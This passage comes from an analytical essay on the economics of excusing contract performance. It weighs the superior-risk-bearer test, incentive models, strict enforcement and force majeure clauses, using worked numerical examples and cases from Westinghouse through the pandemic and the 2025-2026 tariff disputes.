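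On balance, the test favours holding Westinghouse to its prices. Westinghouse could have removed the risk at the start by buying ahead, whereas the utilities could only have divided up the loss afterwards. A court following Posner's later reasoning in Carbon County would reach the same result without the test, because it would treat the fixed price as already allocating the risk.

### Plausible arguments on both sides

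Michael Trebilcock objected in 1988 that the test rarely gives a firm answer. By Lando's account, he thought one can usually argue just as persuasively that the other party is the superior risk bearer, so courts' reasons will always be open to challenge. Transatlantic supports his objection, because the operator knew more about the cost of detours but the government may have known more about the politics.

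The pump example has a similar conflict, because the seller knows how often his works flood and the buyer knows what a stoppage would cost her. Triantis also criticised the test because one party may be better at estimating the probability of an event and the other at estimating the loss, and the test has no rule for weighing these two kinds of knowledge against each other.

Posner and Rosenfield acknowledged that the parties' costs are often similar, but when they are, choosing the wrong party wastes little. In the pump example with the platform, a mistake would cost only $200. The test also settles ties, because the promisor stays bound unless the promisee is the better risk bearer.

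The tie-breaker helps only if courts apply it firmly. The parties to the pump contract could easily spend $50,000 on a lawsuit about a $200 difference in efficiency, because the loser would bear a $200,000 loss. If promisors know that courts will listen to any plausible argument, they will keep bringing such cases. The reply is also weaker where the costs are large and the considerations conflict, as they did for Westinghouse.

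### Risks that no insurer will cover

In 1991, Pietro Trimarchi objected to deciding cases by asking which party could have insured more cheaply. Fire insurance is easy to buy, but Lando reports Trimarchi's view that cover is often unavailable at a reasonable price for a sudden jump in production costs or for losses from a pandemic. Insurers set premiums from records of past losses, and there are few records for rare events. The test makes little sense if neither party could have bought a policy.

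Posner and Rosenfield have a partial answer, because they counted self-insurance and diversification as well as insurance policies. Westinghouse could have protected itself against high uranium prices by buying uranium in advance, even though it could not have bought an insurance policy against them. Similarly, a manufacturer can keep extra stock, and a buyer can use two suppliers. The test is also comparative, so it still works when neither party can protect itself well, as long as one can do it better than the other.

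The answer fails when nobody could have taken such steps at a reasonable cost and one event damages most contracts at once. Pooling does not help then, and a shock to the whole economy may leave both parties close to bankruptcy. Trimarchi saw the main reason for granting relief as preventing the disruption caused by a firm's financial distress. His approach would separate the two cases, since $44,000 is a modest loss for a shipping company and $2 billion is a serious one for almost anyone. Its weakness is that it treats a firm with few reserves more generously than a prudent competitor, which would have to pay.

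Camero also objects that courts using the test consider who could have insured, without asking whether that party actually did. She proposes making the existence of insurance or a similar guarantee one of the factors. This is easier to prove than whether a party could have insured, and courts would not have to rely on a policy that nobody bought. But if courts put losses on whoever had insurance, a party could improve its chances of avoiding a loss by not insuring.

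### The theory and the decided cases

Posner and Rosenfield also offered their theory as an explanation of what courts already do, and Lando reports that they found it broadly fitted the cases. Eric Posner disagreed, mainly because he thought excuse spreads risk badly even when the promisee is the better risk bearer.

The pump example shows what he meant. Suppose the seller expects a profit of $20,000 and has spent $50,000 on parts when the flood comes. If the buyer were really his insurer, she would pay him $70,000, leaving him with the same profit as if he had delivered. Courts never order a disappointed buyer to pay this, so an excused seller loses the $50,000.

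He is right that excuse is poor insurance, but the court's alternative is to enforce the promise. The seller would then lose the $50,000 and also owe $200,000 in damages. Excuse reduces his loss from $250,000 to $50,000, which is worth a lot to a risk-averse seller. Lando finds that excuse can allocate risk better than expectation damages, but only if he leaves out the cost of disputes.

The theory also does not easily explain why courts often excuse promisors when performance is impossible but rarely when it is only very expensive, since the promisee may be the better risk bearer in either case. Lando suggests that excusing promisors only for impossibility produces fewer disputes, because people can usually agree on whether a hall has burned down but will argue about whether a cost increase is extreme. This explanation is plausible, but it depends on the cost of disputes, which Posner and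 Rosenfield did not weigh against better risk allocation.

Individual decisions are also hard to reconcile with this principle. Lando compares Hein v Fox, in which a Montana court refused relief in 1953 after the Korean War caused a steel shortage, with a later part of the Florida dispute. Westinghouse had given the utility options for disposing of the plant's spent fuel, and the government then went back on its promise to provide reprocessing. The appeals court granted Westinghouse relief in 1987, and Lando cannot see what separates the two cases. One could argue that no company can insure against a change in government policy, but also that a reactor builder understood that risk better than its customer.

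This makes Trebilcock's objection more serious. If a skilled lawyer can present either party as the superior risk bearer, the theory could have fitted the opposite results nearly as well, so its fit with most of the decided cases is weak evidence for it.

Eric Posner also doubted that the theory was good advice to judges, which it could be even if it described the law badly. He thought courts lacked the information they would need to follow it.

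### What a court would need to know

The pump example shows how precise that information may have to be. With the platform available, the seller is the better risk bearer if the chance of a flood is 1 percent. If the chance is really 0.8 percent and premiums change in proportion, the buyer's cover costs $1,920 and the seller's total is $2,080, so the buyer should bear the risk. No court can measure the probability of a rare flood precisely enough to tell 0.8 percent from 1 percent.

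Courts also have to estimate the chance of a flood after it has happened. Camero describes an experiment by the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff, who gave two groups the same account of a historical event and a list of four possible outcomes. He told only one group which outcome had occurred, and that group consistently rated it as more likely than the other group did. A judge who knows the flood happened may think the chance was 5 percent. At that figure the buyer's cover would cost $12,000 and the seller's total would be $4,600, so a case that was nearly even before the flood would seem clearly to go against the seller.

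Eric Posner found that economists are inconsistent about what courts can know. To excuse the right promisors, a court has to know whether performance would have cost more than it was worth to the promisee. Yet economists who defend expectation damages usually assume that courts cannot find this out, and therefore leave the promisor to decide whether to perform or pay. Business practice gives his doubts some support. *The Impossibility of Simple Models of Impossibility in Contract Law* (Bayern, 2019) reports that none of the firms in Uri Benoliel's study of commercial contracts had explicitly adopted the superior-risk-bearer test.

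Judges can identify the better risk bearer more easily by comparing types of parties instead of individuals. In Transatlantic, the D.C. Circuit relied on what shipowners generally know and can insure against, and did not need to work out the probability that Egypt would block the Suez Canal. A rule that shipowners bear the cost of detours is a majoritarian default, and it will sometimes put the loss on the wrong party. But a shipowner who knows the rule can charge for the risk or negotiate a different term. That is much harder if who bears the loss depends on evidence that a court will collect only after the canal has closed.

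## Work out how excuse affects behaviour before and after the event

The rule that decides who bears a loss also affects what people do before and after anything goes wrong. Economists who study these effects usually treat excuse as a rule about damages, under which a promisor who doesn't perform owes full expectation damages if the cost of performing is below some threshold and nothing if it is above. Alan Sykes takes this approach in *The Doctrine of Commercial Impracticability in a Second-Best World* (1990). In his model, a seller promises something worth V to the buyer for a price r, and the cost of performing, c, is random and unknown to both sides when they sign.

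Suppose a boatyard agrees to build a tour boat for $100,000 (r). The boat is worth $140,000 to the operator who ordered it (V), and it would normally cost $80,000 to build (c). If the yard breaches, it owes V − r, which is $40,000. It will therefore build the boat as long as it would lose less than $40,000 by doing so, which means as long as c is below V, or $140,000. This is efficient, since a boat that costs more than it is worth should not be built.

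| Cost of building | Full damages | Excuse above $120,000 | Excuse above $150,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $80,000 | Builds, gains $20,000 | Builds, gains $20,000 | Builds, gains $20,000 |
| $130,000 | Builds, loses $30,000 | Walks away, loses nothing | Builds, loses $30,000 |
| $200,000 | Breaches, pays $40,000 | Walks away, loses nothing | Walks away, loses nothing |

A threshold of $120,000 is too low because at a cost of $130,000 the boat is still worth building, but the yard will refuse to build it unless the operator offers to pay more. A threshold of $150,000 never prevents the yard from building a boat that is worth building, and only moves a $40,000 loss from the yard to the operator. Excuse at that level can be justified only by its effect on risk or on the parties' other choices.

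### Precaution, reliance and disclosure

Suppose there is a 25 percent chance that steel prices will push the cost to $200,000. The yard can reduce this chance to 15 percent by ordering its steel early, for an extra $3,000. If the boat is not built, the two sides together lose $60,000, the difference between what the boat is worth and what it normally costs. Ordering early therefore reduces their average loss by $6,000.

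A yard that owes full damages has the right incentive to order early, because it stands to lose its own $20,000 profit and pay $40,000 as well. If it expects to be excused, it would lose only the profit. Ordering early would then save it $2,000 on average, which is less than the $3,000 cost, so the yard will not do it.

Courts guard against this by refusing to excuse a promisor who was at fault. Kennedy's master's essay reviewing this literature, *Frustration of Purpose and the Voluntary Acceptance of Contractual Obligations* (2011), treats a failure to take reasonable steps as breach of an implied promise. But the court has to decide afterwards whether ordering early was a reasonable step.

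Full damages have the opposite effect on the promisee, who may rely on the contract too much. Before the season starts, the operator can spend $10,000 on advertising that will bring in $12,000 if the boat arrives. There is a 1 in 4 chance that it won't, so the advertising brings in $9,000 on average, $1,000 less than it costs. She will still buy it if damages cover her lost gains, because she then gets the $12,000 either from passengers or from the yard. She makes $2,000, and the yard's expected damages rise by $3,000.

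If the court excuses the yard, she gets nothing from the advertising when the boat fails to arrive. The advertising then brings in $9,000 on average and costs $10,000, so she doesn't buy it. However, she would have to expect courts to excuse more than two-thirds of failures before she decided against it. If they excused only half, the advertising would still bring in $10,500 on average.

A court could also discourage the advertising without releasing the yard. Christopher Bruce suggested in 1982 that the promisor could stay liable, but only for the loss that would have occurred if the promisee had taken sensible precautions. In the boat example, damages would exclude the $12,000, and the yard would still have a reason to order its steel early. But the court would have to know the chance of failure to tell that the advertising was excessive. At a 10 percent chance, the same advertising has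 an expected gain of $10,800 and is worth buying.

The operator also needs to know that chance. If she thinks it is 5 percent, she values the advertising at $11,400 and buys it even though she expects the court to excuse the yard. The yard may have a better estimate, but telling her would weaken its bargaining position on price. Kennedy reports that Bruce considered treating a failure to disclose such a risk as a failure to take precautions, or as fraud.

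The yard can also reveal what it knows by offering to take the risk. A guarantee to pay $40,000 in the event of failure costs an average of $2,000 for a yard with a 5 percent chance of failure and $10,000 for one with a 25 percent chance. If operators will pay $5,000 extra for the guarantee, only the more reliable yard gains by offering it. Kennedy cites Cenini, Luppi and Parisi, who argue that a party may accept a risk for this reason even when the other side could bear it more cheaply.

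### Mitigation

After the yard fails to deliver, the operator may be able to hire another boat and cut her loss from $40,000 to $15,000. If the court excuses the yard, she bears the loss herself, so she has good reason to do this. She would have no reason to if damages covered her whole loss whatever she did. But a separate rule of contract law denies damages for losses that the promisee could reasonably have avoided, so excuse adds an incentive mainly where courts cannot tell what she could have done.

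Excuse also weakens the promisor's incentive to limit the harm. A yard that will owe damages can reduce them by warning the operator early, while other boats are still for hire, but a yard that expects to owe nothing doesn't gain from giving that warning. This is a good reason for the Uniform Commercial Code to require a seller to notify the buyer before relying on excuse.

### Sykes's doubts about courts

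Excuse therefore tends to improve the promisee's choices and worsen the promisor's. It also changes how much risk each side carries. Suppose, ignoring the advertising and the early order, that the boat has a three-in-four chance of costing $80,000 and a one-in-four chance of costing $200,000. Under full damages, the yard gains $20,000 in the first case and loses $40,000 in the second, for an average gain of $5,000. The operator gains $40,000 in both cases.

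If the law excuses the yard when the cost is $200,000, the operator will want a lower price. A price of about $86,700 leaves both sides with the same average gain as before. The yard now makes either about $6,700 or nothing, which is much better for it if it is risk-averse. But the operator now gains either $53,300 or nothing instead of a certain $40,000, which is worse for her if she is risk-averse too.

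Sykes concluded that excuse can't be justified as a way of allocating risk when the promisor is risk-neutral, meaning it cares only about the average outcome. When the promisor is risk-averse, either excuse or enforcement may be better, depending on how much each party dislikes risk. As Kennedy reads him, Sykes found no excuse rule that was reliably better than strict enforcement, given what courts can know about the parties' preferences.

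Lando adds that Sykes had similar doubts about incentives. A court would have to judge whether less wasteful reliance and better mitigation by the promisee outweigh weaker precautions by the promisor. In the boat example, it would need to know V, r, the distribution of c, the price of early steel, and the return on the operator's advertising. This need for information is a stronger objection to excuse than the vagueness of the standard, since a precise threshold in the wrong place would also do harm.

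Kennedy proposes that a court should at least release the parties if enforcement in the new circumstances would have made the contract a bad bargain, on average, for one of them when they signed it. A yard that normally makes $20,000 and pays $40,000 when it fails would meet this test if the chance of failure were above 1 in 3. The test respects what the parties agreed to, but Sykes's objection still applies, because a court would need to know the probability of the event and something about each side's attitude to risk. The test is also least helpful for very rare events. If the chance of failure were 1 in 100, a risk-neutral yard's loss would have to exceed $1,980,000 for the contract to have been a bad bargain.

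### Damages between zero and the full amount

In *Contract Breach and Contract Discharge Due to Impossibility* (1988), Michelle White questioned the choice between full damages and none. She treated excuse as zero damages and found that zero is rarely the best amount. She would have courts abandon excuse and set damages at the level that best balances incentives to perform, incentives to rely, and the allocation of risk.

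A fixed award of $20,000 in the boat example shows why awarding nothing does badly. The yard would lose $40,000 from a failure, counting its lost profit, so it would be worth spending $3,000 to order steel early and save $4,000. The operator would not buy the advertising, because the award does not rise with her spending. The yard also carries less risk than under full damages. However, unless the operator agreed to pay more, the yard would refuse to build at any cost between $120,000 and $140,000, even though the boat would still be worth building.

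Kennedy replies that White's conclusion is close to a tautology, because damages set at the efficient level must do at least as well as no damages. He argues that courts can't work out that level case by case, and he expects that the uncertainty would lead parties to write their own damages clauses. His reply is a convincing objection to her remedy, but it doesn't justify excuse, because a court that can't find the right amount of damages has no reason to think that amount is zero.

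### Insurance against lost investment

Anderlini, Felli and Postlewaite, in *Courts of Law and Unforeseen Contingencies*, give a more favourable account. In their model, the court can only uphold or void a contract, and if it voids it, the parties can negotiate a new one. The seller is risk-averse and the buyer is risk-neutral. An unforeseen event may raise the seller's cost, but it raises the value of the goods to the buyer by the same amount, so the sale is always worth making.

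Before the event, the buyer can invest to make the goods worth more to her. She keeps the return if the court upholds the contract, but if the court voids it, the seller sets the new price and takes the whole return. She therefore invests until the cost of a little more investment equals its return multiplied by the probability that the court will uphold the contract.

Suppose an investment of size e costs 5e² and adds 10e to the value of the goods, both in thousands of dollars. A buyer who is sure the court will uphold the contract chooses e = 1, which adds $5,000 after costs. If courts void one contract in ten, she chooses e = 0.9, and the net gain falls only to $4,950. The loss is much larger if they void half, because she then chooses e = 0.5 and the net gain falls to $3,750.

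The harm to investment depends only on how often courts void contracts, but the insurance is worth most when the risk is largest. Whatever share of contracts a court voids, it should therefore void the ones with the largest risks. Anderlini and colleagues prove that the best rule in their model sets a threshold of risk above which the court voids the contract. Under this rule, the court always voids some contracts, because the risk can grow without limit while the return on investment can't. It also upholds some risky ones, because insurance against a small risk is worth less than the investment it discourages.

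Whether excuse usefully discourages spending, as it did in the advertising example, depends on whether the exchange is still worth making after the event. The operator's advertising was wasted whenever the boat did not come, and full damages gave her no reason to take that risk into account. In the model of Anderlini and colleagues, the goods always arrive and the investment always pays off, so a buyer who fears losing the return spends too little. Excuse after a fire that destroys a music hall is closer to the advertising example, and excuse after a rise in shipping costs is closer to the model.

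Their court needs less information than Sykes thought necessary, but still a good deal. It must be able to tell roughly how large the risk was, even though it cannot measure the actual costs. If it could measure them, the parties could have tied the price to them. In their example of the Suez detour, a court could see that the detour was costly but might be unable to value the ship's extra time at sea.

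The court must also estimate how many later contracts its ruling will affect. A decision to excuse the shipowner might cover only another closure of Suez, or the closure of any canal, or any event that raises the cost of transport. A broader ruling puts more investment at risk, and a judge can limit that risk by writing a narrow opinion.

It also matters which party made the investment. In Selland Pontiac-GMC v King (1986), a dealer agreed to supply four bus chassis, and the company that was to build the bodies went out of business. The court let the buyer cancel. Anderlini and colleagues think the dealer had probably spent a significant amount by then, so rulings like this will make sellers invest less. In Lloyd v Murphy (1944), a tenant had leased land to sell cars, and wartime rules then severely restricted car sales. The court held him to the rent. Any large investment was probably the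 tenant's own, so releasing him would have discouraged little investment. In Krell v Henry, neither side seems to have invested much, and Anderlini and colleagues think the decision was more likely based on fairness.

Some of the model's assumptions favour excuse. The buyer doesn't mind risk, and the event that hurts the seller also makes the goods more valuable to her. Anderlini and colleagues say the second assumption is only for convenience, but the results depend on the seller having some bargaining power after the court voids the contract. They also concede that parties like those in the model could try to copy the court's rule privately.

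### Which events the parties would excuse

In 1988, Victor Goldberg looked at the kind of event instead of the size of the loss. He argued that parties would seldom choose to excuse a promisor for a change in market conditions, but would be much more willing to do so for an event that affects only this promisor and is unrelated to the market, such as a fire at its factory.

Suppose a buyer has agreed to pay $100 a ton for a chemical, and the market price at delivery is equally likely to be $90 or $110. If the seller's plant burns down and the court excuses the seller, the buyer has to buy elsewhere. She pays $110 half the time and $90 the other half, so on average the excuse costs her nothing. If the law instead excused the seller whenever the market price reached $110, she would lose the contract when it would have saved her $10 a ton, but would still have to pay $100 when the market price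 was $90.

On this account, a rise in the price of steel should not excuse the boatyard, but a lightning strike that destroys its workshop might. The argument is weaker for goods that the buyer can't get elsewhere, such as a custom-built boat, because the buyer suffers the same loss whether or not the cause had anything to do with the market.

The official comments on the Uniform Commercial Code are only partly consistent with Goldberg's view. Under the comment that Anderlini and colleagues quote, a rise or collapse in the market is not by itself a ground for excuse, but a severe shortage caused by a war, an embargo or a local crop failure is, if it markedly raises the seller's costs. A war or an embargo usually raises the market price as well, so a court following Goldberg's reasoning would refuse some of the excuses that the comment permits.

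### Avoidance and disputes

A promisor may also respond to a heavy obligation by trying to get out of it. Givati and Kaplan (2022), in *A New Theory of Impossibility, Impracticability, and Frustration*, call spending on this "avoidance investments" and use it to explain why the law allows excuse at all. A firm facing a ruinous contract might, for instance, pay lawyers to search for loopholes or move its assets out of the buyer's reach. These efforts produce nothing of value, and a firm that the law has excused has no need for them. Givati and Kaplan argue that their model explains the main patterns in court decisions, which the risk-bearing theory does not explain well.

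Excuse reduces avoidance by promisors whose costs are far above the threshold but encourages it among those just below. With a threshold of $150,000, a boatyard whose costs reach $145,000 will breach and owe $40,000, while one whose costs reach $151,000 owes nothing. The first yard therefore has a strong reason to let its costs rise or to overstate them in its accounts.

Parties near the threshold are also the most likely to disagree about the outcome. Lando bases his theory on the cost of these disputes and sets aside most of the effects on precaution and reliance. He measures how inefficient a contract has become, which in a sale is the amount by which the cost of performance exceeds its value. A more generous rule of excuse allocates risk better, but it also moves the range where the outcome is uncertain to smaller losses, which are usually more common.

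Suppose lawyers can't predict the result when this excess is within $10,000 of the threshold. Out of 1,000 contracts, 3 have an excess between $90,000 and $110,000, and 20 between $40,000 and $60,000. If the courts lower the threshold from $100,000 to $50,000, the parties to the first 3 contracts no longer have anything to argue about, but the parties to the other 20 now do. Excuse is more attractive where very large losses are almost as common as small ones. Lando suggests that this can happen in long-term contracts when costs change early. A court should therefore consider the losses that could have occurred under such a contract as well as the one that did.

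Vague rules on excuse may not always lead to lawsuits. Givati and colleagues report that new contract cases in the courts of 24 American states fell by about 39 percent in 2020, even though the pandemic disrupted many contracts. In one survey, almost half of retailers said they had received rent reductions. Givati and colleagues argue that uncertainty about excuse helped push parties to compromise, but they don't claim that it reduced litigation. Other civil cases also fell that year, and contract cases in the federal courts stayed level.

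Firms' contracts give mixed evidence about how they weigh better risk allocation against the cost of disputes. Lando points out that force majeure clauses are usually narrow, which suggests that firms don't want courts to adjust their contracts freely. But the clauses are also often vague, even when large firms write them, which suggests that those firms don't want courts to enforce only the literal terms.

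## Consider enforcing every promise unless the parties wrote an excuse

Sykes doubted that courts could learn enough to excuse the right promisors. A court could instead enforce every promise unless the contract itself contains an exception. Johnston (2025), in *An Economic Perspective on Contractual Excuse*, defends this rule and argues that most American courts follow it in practice. He accepts that the law excuses a promisor when the government has forbidden the performance itself.

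### A fixed price as protection

Johnston starts from what people gain by signing a contract in advance, when they could often wait and buy what they need on the day. In his example, the market price of a good will be $50 or $100 with equal probability, and the parties agree now on a price of $75. The table shows what the buyer pays if courts sometimes release a party who would do better on the open market.

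| Rule | Market price $50 | Market price $100 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| No contract | $50 | $100 | $75 |
| Courts always enforce the contract | $75 | $75 | $75 |
| Courts release the seller half the time when the price is high | $75 | $75 or $100 | $81.25 |
| Courts also release the buyer half the time when it is low | $50 or $75 | $75 or $100 | $75 |

In the last row, the average is back at $75, but the buyer still has a 1 in 4 chance of paying the $100 she signed the contract to avoid. If courts always released whichever side the price change hurt, the contract would be worth nothing.

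Real courts release far fewer than half of promisors. If they released the seller in only 2 percent of the cases where the price is high, the average would rise by 25 cents. But the events that lead promisors to ask to be excused are often the ones that move prices most, as in the Westinghouse uranium contracts, and that is when a buyer most needs a fixed price.

Johnston therefore rejects the result in Krell v Henry. Cancelling the processions also destroyed the demand for rooms along the route, and Krell had guarded against a fall in demand by letting his rooms early. If demand had soared instead, Henry could have resold the rooms at a profit, and no court would have accepted higher rents as a reason to release Krell. Henry could also have bought insurance, since British insurers had sold thousands of policies against a cancelled coronation.

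Goldberg thought parties might well excuse a seller whose factory burns down, because the fire has nothing to do with the market. Johnston would hold the seller to the promise even then, because each side has the most control over its own costs. In Taylor v Caldwell, for example, a plumber apparently started the fire by failing to watch a flame, and the owners could have hired a more careful plumber.

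Johnston's proof that a guaranteed price makes risk-averse buyers invest more fails because it assumes that risk aversion alone makes an extra dollar worth less, on average, to a buyer who faces an uncertain price. The usual utility functions for risk aversion imply the opposite. Suppose the goods are worth $125 to the buyer, and she keeps $50 of that after paying the contract price, or either $25 or $75, equally likely, after paying the market price. With logarithmic utility, a standard choice, an extra dollar is worth 1/50, or 0.020, to her under the contract. On the open market it is worth the average of 1/25 and 1/75, or about 0.027. In Johnston's model she would therefore invest more without the contract. Anderlini and colleagues give a better reason to think that excuse discourages investment. Once a court has voided the contract, the seller may capture the return on that investment.

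His argument about precautions holds up better. It concerns a farmer who borrows money to plant a field. Suppose, with invented figures, that she will owe $60,000 at harvest. Drought-resistant seed brings in $100,000 in any weather. Ordinary seed brings in $120,000 in a normal year and nothing in a drought, which happens one year in five on average. If she must always repay and cares only about her average profit, she plants the whole field with resistant seed and makes $40,000.

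If courts cancel the debt whenever a drought leaves her with less than $60,000, she does best by planting just under 60 percent of the field with resistant seed. Her average profit rises to about $50,400, the lender loses $12,000 on average, and the field produces $1,600 less. Courts would hardly ever cancel a loan for this reason, but Johnston cites evidence that federal crop insurance has similarly weakened farmers' incentive to adapt to extreme heat.

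### Making the promisor ask for an exception

Under a no-excuse default, a promisor who wants to be excused if circumstances change has to negotiate a force majeure clause and accept a lower price in return. Asking for the clause also warns the promisee about the risk, much as a penalty default would, so she can spend less in reliance on the promise.

Johnston argues that a broad default is much harder to contract out of. If the test is what reasonable parties would have wanted, a promisor can always argue that no contract is complete and that the exceptions it lists were never meant to be the only ones. Some judges will agree, so no wording reliably excludes the default, and it works almost like a mandatory rule.

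But parties can escape a no-excuse default only if courts enforce the exceptions they write. In Kel Kim v Central Markets, the leading New York case, a company had leased a vacant supermarket for a roller-skating rink and promised to carry at least $1 million of liability insurance. A crisis in the insurance market in the mid-1980s left it unable to buy more than $500,000 of coverage. The lease's force majeure clause listed events such as riots, war and bad weather, and added similar causes beyond the company's control. New York's highest court held that a failure to get insurance was too different from the listed events to count.

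Luo (2024) discusses a dispute over falling oil prices in which a court held that a party relying on a force majeure clause must show that the event was unforeseeable. A dissenting judge objected that the majority was adding a term the parties had not written.

Johnston approves of reading excuse clauses narrowly, but this is a problem for his argument, because only general words can cover an event that nobody has imagined. He criticises a federal appeals court for excusing the auction house Phillips from an agreement to auction a painting during the pandemic. The clause covered "circumstances beyond our or your reasonable control", followed by examples that the parties introduced with "without limitation", so the court seems to have enforced an exception the parties chose. Johnston's best answer is that parties can name broad categories of risk, as Triantis argued. Many leases, for example,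 listed government orders even though nobody had predicted COVID-19.

### Why firms may prefer the text

In *Contract Theory and the Limits of Contract Law*, Schwartz and Scott (2003) reach a similar position for contracts between firms. Firms contract to maximize their joint gain, and the state shares that goal as long as the deal harms no one else. Courts should therefore apply the rules that firms prefer. In *Contract Interpretation Redux*, Schwartz and Scott defend reading these contracts literally and report that a strong majority of American courts still do so.

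This approach is attractive mostly because it lowers costs. A firm with thousands of contracts can tolerate a court that sometimes misreads one, provided the mistakes don't all favour the other side. In return, the firm saves the expense of proving in every dispute what its negotiators intended.

Someone who reads a lease literally must still decide what follows when it does not mention pandemics. Robert Scott addresses this problem in *The Case for Formalism in Relational Contract*. He doubts that courts in a complex economy can write useful defaults or adjust harsh terms fairly, and he thinks their attempts also make the explicit terms less predictable.

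Some evidence supports this view of what firms want. Uri Benoliel's *The Interpretation of Commercial Contracts* (2017) examined 1,521 contracts that companies had filed with the US Securities and Exchange Commission. About 75 percent had a merger clause, which states that the written document is the whole agreement and usually leads courts to read it more literally.

But courts do not always enforce the terms firms write. A promisee who wants more certainty than expectation damages provide cannot get it with a penalty clause, because courts will not enforce one. Schwartz and Sepe (2026) would let sophisticated firms contract out of such rules. They begin with Lake River v Carborundum, in which Judge Posner applied the ban on penalties to strike down a pricing scheme between two businesses.

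### New York and the pandemic cases

Johnston's description of the law relies most heavily on New York. He found 195 New York cases since 1987 that cite or discuss Kel Kim. Only one of them granted excuse, to a person who could not have performed without breaking a court order. He also found no case since 1987 in which a court excused anyone for frustration under New York law. Many firms choose to be subject to these strict rules. A study of almost 3,000 contracts from 2002 securities filings found that about half of the non-merger contracts that chose a governing law chose New York's. The firms may have wanted strict enforcement, or just courts with experience in commercial cases.

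These counts probably understate how often excuse matters. A judge who intends to grant excuse has less reason to discuss the strictest precedent, and a landlord who expects to lose may settle before there is an opinion to count. The counts are also hard to reconcile with the New York decision that released a daycare centre from its lease during the pandemic.

In the pandemic cases Johnston had "found and read", courts rejected the default excuses with very few exceptions. When they did release someone from a contract, they nearly always relied on a force majeure clause. Johnston gives no total and does not explain how he searched, so we can't calculate a success rate from his survey.

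Most of the cases concerned shops and restaurants that had stopped paying rent. Their claims of impossibility failed because a lockdown does not stop a tenant from sending money. Frustration required the lease to lose almost all its value, and the closures were temporary. The clothing company Gap lost on both grounds over two New York stores, which still had some value because it had used them for kerbside collection and online orders. Its lease also listed government controls in a public emergency as a force majeure event, and the judge took this as proof that such controls were foreseeable. The clause therefore prevented Gap from using the default excuses, but did not release it from paying rent.

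The result under the force majeure clauses depended on which duties they excused as well as which events they listed. Hugo Boss's lease covered government orders but did not excuse the tenant from paying money it owed. A wedding contract let the couple cancel because of government regulations, but the venue kept a $3,875 fee that the contract made non-refundable. Clauses that reduced the rent after a "fire or other casualty" did not help tenants, because courts took "casualty" to mean physical damage to the building.

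Andrew Schwartz (not the Alan Schwartz who writes with Scott) disagreed, arguing that COVID-19 was exactly the kind of event frustration was designed for. Johnston's cases show that few courts agreed with him, but Johnston has to rely on the economic argument to show that the rest were right.

### The tariffs of 2025 and 2026

A tariff usually makes a delivery more expensive without preventing it. In April 2025, according to the law firm Quinn Emanuel, a supplier of aircraft components declared force majeure over President Trump's new tariffs. It had little precedent to rely on. Morgan Lewis' *Tariff-Related Commercial Litigation* (2025) discusses four American cases, which courts decided between 2014 and 2022:

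- In TPL v United States, a contractor had agreed to dispose of the Army's ammunition. The government then lifted tariffs on foreign fireworks makers, and the contractor's American customers went bankrupt. The court held that it had accepted the risk of market changes.
- In Kyocera v Hemlock, a maker of solar panels had promised to buy a fixed amount of polysilicon every year for ten years or pay for it anyway. It blamed Chinese subsidies and American tariffs for a collapse in prices. The court held that it had accepted the risk of lower prices "no matter the cause".
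- In Shelter Forest v COSCO, an importer had promised to ship 5,000 containers from China. It signed in April 2018, when the United States had already imposed one of the tariffs it complained of, and it kept shipping after the later ones.
- In Murphy Marine v Dole, a private company took over a state-run port and began charging the firms that unloaded ships. The court accepted that this could have excused one of those firms.

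Murphy Marine is weak support for a seller facing a government tariff. The fees in that case were private charges. The court also assumed the firm's account was true, because it was deciding only whether the case could go ahead.

A large cost increase may not help a seller much either. Foley & Lardner (2025) list earlier cases in which courts refused relief for cost increases of 33 and 56 percent. In Bloomberg Government's *NY Courts Offer Little Escape for Contracts Upended by Tariffs* (2025), lawyers at the firm Steptoe say that sellers will struggle to call the new tariffs unforeseeable, since Trump imposed tariffs in his first term and promised more in his 2024 campaign. They warn that even a clause that names tariffs might fail for this reason. If courts rule that way, they will undermine Johnston's case for a strict default, because parties can only name events they can foresee.

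In February 2026 the Supreme Court struck down the tariffs that Trump had imposed under emergency powers. Clyde & Co's *SCOTUS Invalidates Trump Administration's IEEPA Tariffs and US Administration Response* (2026) notes that the decision gives no guidance on refunds or on which party to a private contract should bear the cost. The administration then introduced other tariffs. In July, the National Law Review's *Arbitration Under Geopolitical Pressure* (2026) still relied on the older American cases.

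*Supply Chain & Tariff Update* (Whitlatch, 2026) lists no decision from the first three months of the year on whether a tariff excuses a promisor. The closest is a Michigan case in which a federal court ordered the only supplier of certain car-roof parts to keep delivering on the existing terms. These reviews give no sign that courts have become more lenient, but they also contain no direct ruling on the new tariffs.

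The Supreme Court's decision also points to a drawback of excuse. If a court had released a seller in 2025, the seller would have escaped its whole contract over a charge it may now be able to recover.

### What firms put in their contracts

Another way to choose a default is to look at what firms write for themselves. Benoliel (2020) did this in *The Impossibility Doctrine in Commercial Contracts*, using 1,926 contracts from SEC filings. He expected few firms to adopt the superior-risk-bearer test, because it is expensive to apply and its results are uncertain. Most contracts kept the legal default on impossibility. No firm explicitly adopted the test, and Bayern adds that few of the clauses that replaced the default even seemed consistent with it.

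This is good evidence that firms don't want a court to decide later by applying Posner and Rosenfield's test. It is weaker evidence against Posner and Rosenfield's claim that parties give each risk to whoever can bear it more cheaply. Two firms that know the seller can best protect a pump against floods can write that the seller bears the risk of floods, without writing "the superior risk bearer shall pay". To tell whether such a clause fits the theory, a researcher would need to know what flood protection and insurance would have cost each side, and contracts rarely contain that information.

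The majority's silence is even harder to interpret. Firms may like the legal default, may have copied an old form, or may have thought a clause on remote events not worth the lawyers' fees. *Consequential Damages Clauses* (2024) examines clauses in merger agreements that may have come from construction and supply contracts, where they had a different purpose. It finds that drafting has since become more deliberate, which suggests that habit and design can shape the same clause at different times. Benoliel looked for statistical patterns in merger clauses that random copying would not produce, and found some. A similar check would be useful for contracts that leave the default on impossibility in place.

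The silence does not clearly support Johnston either. Firms that wanted strict enforcement could have written that no event would excuse performance, and most firms left the default in place. But if courts hardly ever grant excuse, firms that wanted strict enforcement had little reason to add that clause.

### Parties who could not spread the loss

A strict default works best for a firm that has enough other business to absorb the loss from one ruinous contract, or that can insure against it. Johnston thinks insurance answers most of the worry about parties that couldn't absorb the loss themselves. He points out that insurers had offered pandemic cover for years. The Wimbledon tennis tournament paid about $32 million in premiums after the SARS epidemic of 2003 and received about $141 million when it cancelled in 2020. He also argues that insurers could have spread the risk, because lockdowns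 were much lighter in South Dakota than in New York and some essential businesses prospered.

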